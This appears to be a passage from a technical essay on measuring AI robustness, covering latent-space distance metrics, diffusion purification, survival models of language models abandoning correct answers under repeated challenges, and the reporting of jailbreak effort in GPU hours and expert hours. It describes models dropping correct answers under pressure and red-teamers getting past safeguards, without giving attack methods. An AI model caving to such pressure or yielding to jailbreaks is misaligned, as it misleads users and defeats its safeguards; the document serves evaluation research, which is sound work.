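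The projection also shrinks distances. An encoder of the kind described has 16 positions and, if the channels double at each layer, 512 channels per position, or 8,192 values. Keeping eight of 8,192 dimensions shortens a displacement in a random direction by a factor of 32. It is unclear whether this affects the reported figure, because the formula uses the symbol that elsewhere means the vector before projection.

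PrincipaLS does work, though less dramatically than the latent distances suggest. Detectors are usually scored by the probability that they rank a random novel image above a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. For MNIST digits under PGD, this score was 0.051 with no defence, 0.357 with adversarial training and 0.706 with PrincipaLS. Without an attack, the detector with PrincipaLS scored 0.973, so the attack still did considerable harm even though the latent vectors had supposedly hardly moved. One reason may be that the novelty score compares the rebuilt picture with the input, which the attacker can still change.

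A relative measure would also need to include how far the latent vector moves when the image really is different. PrincipaLS tends to rebuild everything as the familiar class, so that distance is probably small too. This tendency is useful for novelty detection but a handicap for ordinary classification. When Lo and colleagues attached PrincipaLS to a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images was 36.0%, compared with 83.3% for adversarial training, and accuracy under PGD was 30.6%, compared with 51.2%.

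### Other reference lengths

Cosine similarity stays the same when vectors are scaled but can change when they are shifted. In the earlier example, the vector turns by 5.9 degrees before the shift and by 1.7 degrees after it. Cosine similarity also does not reflect changes in length, which can change the model's answer. If the next layer adds the two values and subtracts 10, then (3, 4) gives −3 and (6, 8) gives 4, so the answer flips although the angle between the two vectors is zero. The angle is a natural measure for CLIP's text-based classifier, which compares only angles, but a much less natural one for a linear classifier with a bias.

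To remove the effect of the shift, the tester centres the vectors by subtracting their average over a set of reference images, then divides distances by the spread, the root-mean-square distance from that average. A third harmless change, rescaling a single latent value, can still alter the relative distance. Suppose a model has two uncorrelated latent values, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the spread is 1.41. An edit that moves the second value by 1 has a relative distance of 0.71. If the developer multiplies the first value by 10 and divides the weights applied to it by 10, no prediction changes, but the spread rises to 10.05 and the same edit's relative distance falls to 0.10.

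Whitening deals with unequal stretching too. It measures a displacement in standard deviations and allows for correlations between the values:

$$d = \sqrt{\Delta^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\Delta}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference vectors. If the developer applies any invertible matrix A to the latent space, Δ becomes AΔ and Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, so A cancels out of d. In the example, d is 1 both before and after the stretch.

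A drawback of whitening is that it treats every direction as equally important. If a latent value has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the next layer doesn't use it, an edit that moves it by 0.05 counts as five standard deviations but has no effect. Whitening also needs more reference images than latent values. The 136 galaxies would be too few for 256 dimensions, but the full test set of about 7,000 images would be enough.

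A tester can bring in the decision boundary instead. When the next layer is the last one, the gap between the correct logit and a rival's is linear, g = w·h + b, so the distance to the boundary is again |g|/‖w‖. Dividing this by the typical spread survives rescaling and shifting, but unequal stretching still distorts it. The table shows which of the three changes alter each measure:

| Measure | Rescaling | Shift | Unequal stretching |
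|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | Alters | No effect | Alters |
| Distance ÷ length of the vector | No effect | Alters | Alters |
| Cosine similarity | No effect | Alters | Alters |
| Distance ÷ typical spread, after centring | No effect | No effect | Alters |
| Whitened distance | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Boundary distance ÷ typical spread | No effect | No effect | Alters |

The spread of g is a better divisor for the boundary distance because g comes straight from the model's output, so none of the three changes affects it. Even with this divisor, the measure gives only an image's distance from the boundary, not how far an edit moves the image. The same JPEG compression could move an image by 0.1 standard deviations in one model and by 3 in another, even though the image starts two standard deviations from the boundary in both.

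The tester can close this gap by dividing the fall in g by its starting value. In every model, a result of 1 or more then means that the rival has caught up. But this calculation no longer uses the latent vector. It measures only the fraction of its output margin that the model loses. If several non-linear layers follow h, the boundary in latent space is also curved, and finding its nearest point takes another search. Dividing by the square root of the dimension, as with generators, solves none of these problems.

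### When purification moves images away from the original

A distance may explain little when it is measured from the wrong reference point, as research on diffusion purification shows. In this defence, a diffusion model partly noises and then denoises each image before it reaches the classifier, to try to remove any attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean ones, although the natural explanation of the defence is that it moves them closer. With the standard sampler, DDPM, the average ℓ2 distance from the clean image rose from 1.08 to 3.64.

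Embedding distance did not explain the robustness gains from purification either. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares two sets of images by the features that a trained network, Inception, extracts from them. Purification brought the attacked set closer to the clean set on this measure, but Liu and Wei found no consistent relation between that distance and robustness across purification methods and numbers of steps. They report that distance in a semantic space also failed to explain the gains.

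A ratio of two displacements succeeded. The purifier f moves the clean image x₀ as well as the attacked one, so Liu and Wei compared the two outputs with each other. Their compression rate is

$$\frac{\lVert f(x_0+\eta) - f(x_0)\rVert}{\lVert\eta\rVert}$$

where η is the change to the image. They averaged it over random changes of the same size as the attack, and fixed the diffusion model's internal randomness. Otherwise that randomness swamps the effect of η and also misleads the attack: with DDPM, robust accuracy under PGD was 71.9% with the randomness left free and 23.7% with it fixed.

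Across 15 settings (three samplers, each run at five numbers of diffusion steps), robust accuracy rose from 0.1% to 43.0% as the compression rate fell from 0.64 to 0.18, with only two small exceptions. DDIM kept its purified images closest to the clean ones, yet was the least robust of the three samplers at 100 steps.

Liu and Wei predicted robust accuracy from the compression rate and the classifier's distances to an error. If purification shrinks an attack to 23% of its length, the classifier should still classify an image correctly when the nearest error is farther away than 23% of the attack's original length. At 100 steps, the predictions for the three samplers were 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6%, and the measured values were 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%. The method works across samplers because all the lengths are in pixels and one classifier supplies the distances to the boundary, neither of which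 is true of two models with separate representations.

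## Turns, attempts and hours until a language model fails

Researchers have no agreed measure of the distance between two sentences, so tests of language models mostly record effort, such as conversation turns, repeated samples, computing time or hours of expert work. *Time-To-Inconsistency* applies the most developed statistics to such a count, treating the turn at which a model first abandons a correct answer as a survival time.

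### Conversations of up to eight turns

The data come from MT-Consistency, a benchmark of 700 questions in 39 academic subjects. They cover nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. A model that answered a question correctly received up to eight follow-up messages that challenged the answer, for example by asking whether the model was sure. T is the position of the first follow-up that led to a wrong answer. If the model's answer was still correct after the eighth follow-up, the conversation counts as right-censored.

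The corpus contains 36,951 turns. With nine models, 700 questions and a limit of eight turns per conversation, there were between 4,619 and 6,300 conversations. The paper reports the censored share only for a test set of 140 conversations, of which 52 (37%) survived all eight turns. The test set was meant to contain a fifth of all conversations, which would be at least 924. Since 140 is exactly a fifth of the 700 questions, the 37% may not describe all nine models.

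### Hazard and the Cox model

The hazard is the risk of failing at turn t for a conversation that has survived until then:

$$h(t) = P(T = t \mid T \ge t), \qquad S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(u)\bigr)$$

With a hazard of 10% at every turn, 43% of conversations survive eight turns. With a hazard of 20%, only 17% do.

In the test set, the conversations that failed did so at turn 5.7 on average. If the risk of failure were the same at every turn and 37% of conversations still survived, that average would be 3.9. The risk therefore seems to rise as the conversation goes on, as the paper also concludes. Continued pressure may make the model more likely to fail, or the more persuasive messages may tend to come later.

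The Cox model describes how other variables, called covariates, change the hazard:

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,\exp(\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2 + \dots)$$

The Cox model does not restrict the shape of the baseline hazard h₀, but it assumes that each covariate's hazard ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the hazard, is the same at every turn.

The covariates are the model, the subject, question difficulty, prompt length and three measures of semantic drift. A separate network turns each text into a vector, and the drift between two texts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. Prompt-to-prompt drift compares consecutive follow-ups, and context-to-prompt drift compares a follow-up with the conversation so far. Cumulative drift is the sum of the prompt-to-prompt values.

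For GPT-4o, the hazard ratio for prompt-to-prompt drift was about 4.7. If that is the effect of one full unit of drift, a drift of 0.2 raises the hazard by 36%. A statistical check found that this effect changes over the conversation (p = 0.032 in the simpler Cox model), but the model assumes it is constant, so the 4.7 is best read as an average over turns.

### Stretching the time to failure

An accelerated failure time (AFT) model applies the covariates to time instead of risk:

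$$\log T = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$$

Here μ is a weighted sum of the covariates, ε is random noise and σ sets how widely the times spread. The distribution chosen for ε determines whether T follows a Weibull, log-normal or log-logistic curve. Adding Δ to μ multiplies every survival time by exp(Δ), the acceleration factor.

Suppose a quarter of conversations fail by turn 3 and half by turn 5. A covariate that adds 0.69 to μ doubles these times, because exp(0.69) is about 2, so a quarter fail by turn 6 and half by turn 10. With a cap of eight turns, a tester can check the first prediction but has to rely on the formula for the second.

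For GPT-4o, the acceleration factor for prompt-to-prompt drift was about 0.15, so more drift meant earlier failure, in agreement with the Cox model.

### How well the models predicted failure

The concordance index measures how often a model correctly predicts which of two conversations fails first; guessing would score 0.5. The best AFT models scored 0.874 on the test set, and the better Cox model scored 0.868. A random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.845. These scores are too close to be strong evidence about which kind of model is right.

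The paper puts more weight on calibration, where the gap was much larger. It measures calibration with the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted survival probabilities. Over the eight turns, the score averaged about 0.18 for the AFT models and 0.34 for the Cox models.

However, the scores at turn 8 are suspicious. The Cox models scored about 0.446, worse than the 0.25 they would get by predicting 50% for every conversation. The log-normal AFT models scored 0.000, which seems to require correctly predicting, with near certainty, which conversations survive.

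More likely, the scoring dropped the survivors or treated them as failures, because their recorded time is also 8. A model that predicts no survivors would then get a perfect score. If so, the cap produced part of the AFT models' advantage.

### Does accumulated drift protect a model?

The paper makes the surprising claim that cumulative drift protects a model. The estimated acceleration factors ranged from 1.4 to 2.6 across models, and the researchers suggest that models adapt to a conversation that keeps shifting.

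Cumulative drift also grows with the length of the conversation, because it sums the drift between consecutive prompts. A conversation that fails at turn 2 has one such value, while one that survives eight turns has seven. The AFT models use a summary of drift for each conversation. If that summary covers only the turns up to the failure, longer survival will be correlated with higher cumulative drift even if drift has no effect on survival.

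The Cox model avoids this problem by comparing conversations at the same turn. But conversations that have already survived large shifts are a selected group, probably with easier questions or firmer answers, so their lower risk doesn't show that the language model adapted.

The paper's survival curves are also hard to reconcile with a protective effect of cumulative drift. It classes the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk and reports a median survival of 4.2 turns for them, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk conversations.

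Even the harmful effect of sudden drift is hard to interpret. The follow-ups come from eight fixed templates, so the drift between two of them depends mostly on which template follows which. The statistics therefore can't separate the effect of a large change of meaning from the effect of a message that happens to be persuasive.

A prediction can be useful without an explanation. The researchers built a monitor that raises an alert when the predicted risk of failure within the next two turns passes a threshold. It warned before failure in 76% of the 88 conversations that failed, with a median lead of two turns, and raised an alert in 19% of the 52 that survived. A simple threshold on drift warned before 62% of the failures and raised an alert in 32% of the surviving conversations. Some alerts in surviving conversations may have been correct, because a conversation that survives turn 8 could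 fail at turn 9.

### When some runs never fail

Like the Kaplan-Meier estimator, both kinds of model assume that censoring is unrelated to the risk of failure. A cap of eight turns for everyone meets this condition.

The AFT models also imply that every conversation would eventually fail, because the log-normal and log-logistic survival curves approach zero, as the Weibull curve does. The Cox model doesn't require this, since its baseline hazard can fall to zero, but it has no term for conversations that never fail.

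A cure model does. The name comes from medicine, where some patients are cured and never relapse:

$$S(t) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,S_u(t)$$

Here π is the share that never fails and S_u is the survival curve of the rest. *Time-To-Inconsistency* does not use such a model, and eight turns would probably have been too few to estimate π.

The table compares the percentage of survivors in two invented populations of conversations. In the first, every conversation eventually fails, following a Weibull curve with scale 8 and k = 2. In the second, 20% never fail, and the rest follow a Weibull curve with scale 6.65 and k = 2.2.

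| Turn | All eventually fail | 20% never fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.9 | 94.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| 6 | 57.0 | 56.0 |
| 8 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| 12 | 10.5 | 22.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 20.1 |

Through turn 8, the curves differ by at most about one percentage point. The standard error at that turn is about four points for 140 conversations and 0.7 for the full corpus of 5,000, so the two populations would be hard to tell apart even with the full corpus. At turn 16, a hundred conversations would be enough to distinguish them. Running fewer conversations for longer is therefore a better way to test whether some answers are permanently safe.

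### Failure times for image classifiers

In *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) fitted Cox and AFT models to attacks on image classifiers, measuring time in seconds. They trained ResNets with 18 to 152 layers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each network had either no defence or one of four simple ones, such as adding noise to the training images or rejecting low-confidence answers. They left out adversarial training because it takes too long. They ran each of six attacks on 100 images per configuration and stopped the iterative attacks after ten iterations.

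Deeper networks survived longer, but in the Weibull AFT model, prediction time accounted for most of the difference. An attacker has to run the network at every iteration, so a slow network slows the attack down. If two networks both fail at the third iteration, and an iteration takes 2 milliseconds on one and 10 on the other, their survival times are 6 and 30 milliseconds. Meyers and colleagues conclude that depth adds little real robustness. They could separate the two effects because they included prediction time as a covariate, whereas ranking the networks by survival time alone would have favoured the deep ones.

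The Weibull model's concordance of 0.92 on held-out data is less impressive than it sounds, because the model mostly predicts how long an attack runs, which depends largely on the type of attack and the speed of the network. Meyers and colleagues timed each batch of images and divided by the number of images, so an image that failed at the first iteration got the same time as one that survived all ten.

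They also propose a score that compares the developer's effort with the attacker's:

$$\bar C = \frac{t_{\text{train}}}{E[T]}$$

The score is the training time per image divided by the expected survival time under attack. A model counts as broken if its score is well above 1, because it then takes longer to train than to attack. Every configuration tested did very badly against PGD and its simpler relative, the fast gradient method.

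The expected survival time in this score is a restricted mean, because it counts time only up to the latest observation. It therefore understates how long a robust model lasts. A developer can improve the score without making the model more robust, by training for less time or slowing down its predictions.

A follow-up, *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024), adds the type of graphics card and the batch size as covariates. It finds that newer, more powerful hardware shortens training, but that the extra money and power it requires far outweigh the small gain in accuracy. In his thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), Meyers says the result shows that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without reducing accuracy. But measuring robustness in seconds can make a slower chip look like a defence even when the attack needs just as many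 iterations.

### Asking the same question repeatedly

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets 99 safe answers may get an unsafe one on the next attempt. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) treats the number of samples until the first unsafe answer as each prompt's survival time. The sampling budget is limited, so this time is right-censored for prompts that produce no unsafe answer within their allocation.

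The paper calculates a lower bound on each prompt's survival time, T, instead of estimating T itself. The bound is a number of samples that T should reach with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A bound is easier to check under a cap, because 50 safe samples are enough to show that T is above 50.

How the tester divides the sampling budget affects which bounds can be checked. Splitting 100,000 samples equally among 1,000 prompts gives each prompt 100, too few to check a bound of 500. Giving 500 samples each to 200 of the prompts makes that check possible. The method treats this allocation as part of the experimental design. A tester who sets the limits also knows how likely each prompt was to be censored and can correct for it.

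After calibration, a trained predictor gives the bound for a new prompt without sampling any answers. The guarantee applies on average to prompts like those used for calibration. It doesn't hold against an attacker who looks for the worst prompts or rewords them after each refusal.

Repeated attempts at one prompt follow the same formula as random restarts if p, the chance of an unsafe answer, is the same on every attempt. But p differs between prompts, so the share of prompts with at least one unsafe answer can level off for a while before rising again. Suppose p is 10% for half the prompts and 0.01% for the other half. That share is 50% after 50 attempts per prompt, 55% after 1,000 and 82% after 10,000. A tester who stopped at 1,000 might conclude that almost half the prompts are permanently safe, although none are.

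Developers often report results for a fixed set of tests instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to provide what its safeguards are meant to block.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, these rates would raise the average number of attempts before a request gets through from 2.4 to 11.8. But if Astra refuses most of the requests every time and answers the rest every time, repeating a request doesn't help the attacker. A single refusal rate is consistent with both cases, so it can't replace a curve of success rate against number of attempts.

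### Computing time spent on the search

Developers also automate the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU to search GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of forbidden requests. That is about 80 years of computing on one A100, or a month on 1,000.

The total shows how much searching OpenAI did, but it isn't a time to failure. A 700,000-hour search has the same total whether it finds nothing or finds a jailbreak every 1,000 hours. OpenAI also fixes reported jailbreaks and tests again, so the hours are spread over several versions of the safeguards, some of which no longer exist.

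A useful record would list each version, the GPU hours spent on it and whether the search succeeded. Unsuccessful searches would count as right-censored.

Comparing the attacker's computation with the model's also requires a figure for the defence, such as the GPU hours used to train or run the safeguards. Meyers and colleagues propose a score that makes this kind of comparison for image classifiers. For language models, a total for the attack alone would be less informative than a measure of how the computation needed for a working jailbreak changes when the developer doubles the computation used for defence.

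### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known figures for human effort come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The institute's experts attack models and record how long they take to develop a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts only if it reliably extracts forbidden information that is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give.

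The report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. The first failed after 10 minutes of expert time and the second after more than 7 hours. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement, calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

The institute is more careful, describing progress as uneven and saying that the report isn't meant to benchmark specific models or developers. It also doesn't identify the two systems as successive models from one company.

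Its experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, so the published times need no correction for censored efforts, which end before a jailbreak is found. But the times can't show how long a system might resist attack beyond the time testers are willing to spend.

The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends heavily on what the attacker asks for. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk by the institute's Xander Davies, reports 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also reports that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard science test, a measure of general ability, explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

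The institute later developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This time isn't directly comparable with that of the system that took seven hours, because the requests were of a different kind. The six-hour result also applies to an earlier version of the safeguards, which OpenAI then updated, and the institute couldn't verify the final version.

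### Can hours be compared across models?

The AFT formula helps to show what a comparison of hours involves:

$$\log T = \text{safeguards} - \text{experience} - \text{tools} - \text{known attacks} + \sigma\varepsilon$$

The first term is the strength of the safeguards. The next three describe the attacker, and each shortens the time. A ratio between two systems compares their safeguards only if the other terms are the same for both.

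Experience and better tools tend to make later systems look weaker. If the institute's experts worked twice as fast by the second test, and better tools doubled their speed again, the original team would have needed 28 hours. The ratio would then be 168 instead of about 40.

Knowledge of existing attacks has the opposite effect. The 10 minutes were spent finding and applying a vulnerability that was already public, while the second system required a new jailbreak. If the public vulnerability had originally taken someone five hours to discover, the ratio between the two systems, measured from scratch, would be about 1.4. The 10 minutes still matter in practice because real attackers could use the public vulnerability too, but they measure exposure to known attacks, whereas the 7 hours measure how hard it was to find a new one.

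Testing tools change from one model to the next. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked whether jailbreaks from earlier testing periods still worked and ran new searches with its latest automated attackers. The first test holds the attacks constant, but it favours the newer model if developers have already fixed the weaknesses those attacks exploit. The second is more realistic, but it can't be fairly compared with tests of another model that used older attackers. Running the latest attackers on both models would remove the difference in attackers.

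The small number of attempts is a separate problem. Even for a single system, the time to a jailbreak will vary between experts and with luck. Suppose each time follows an exponential distribution, which means that the hazard is constant. If two systems are equally strong, the chance that one particular system takes at least r times as long as the other is

$$\frac{1}{1+r}$$

Times of ten minutes and seven hours give r = 42. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 5% of the time between equally strong systems. The 95% confidence interval for the true ratio of the average times runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. The two times therefore provide some evidence of a difference but hardly any information about its size.

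The effort experts need may vary less than an exponential distribution implies, which would narrow the interval. The evidence would be weaker if the pair was picked from a larger set of tests because it was striking. With five independent efforts on each system and the same ratio of averages, the interval would narrow to 11–156. The experts would have to work separately, because a second expert who has seen the first one's solution needs only minutes.

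A fair comparison would give the same group of experts both systems in random order, with the same tools and the same list of known attacks. It would also set a time limit in advance and report the efforts that reached it.

Suppose five experts work on a system with a limit of 10 hours each. Two succeed, after 3 and 7 hours, and three run out of time. The successful efforts average 5 hours, but under a constant hazard, the estimated mean time to success is the total time divided by the number of successes, 40/2 = 20 hours. If none of the five had succeeded in their combined 50 hours, the mean would be above about 17 hours with 95% confidence. Either result would be more informative about the safeguards than the fastest time alone.
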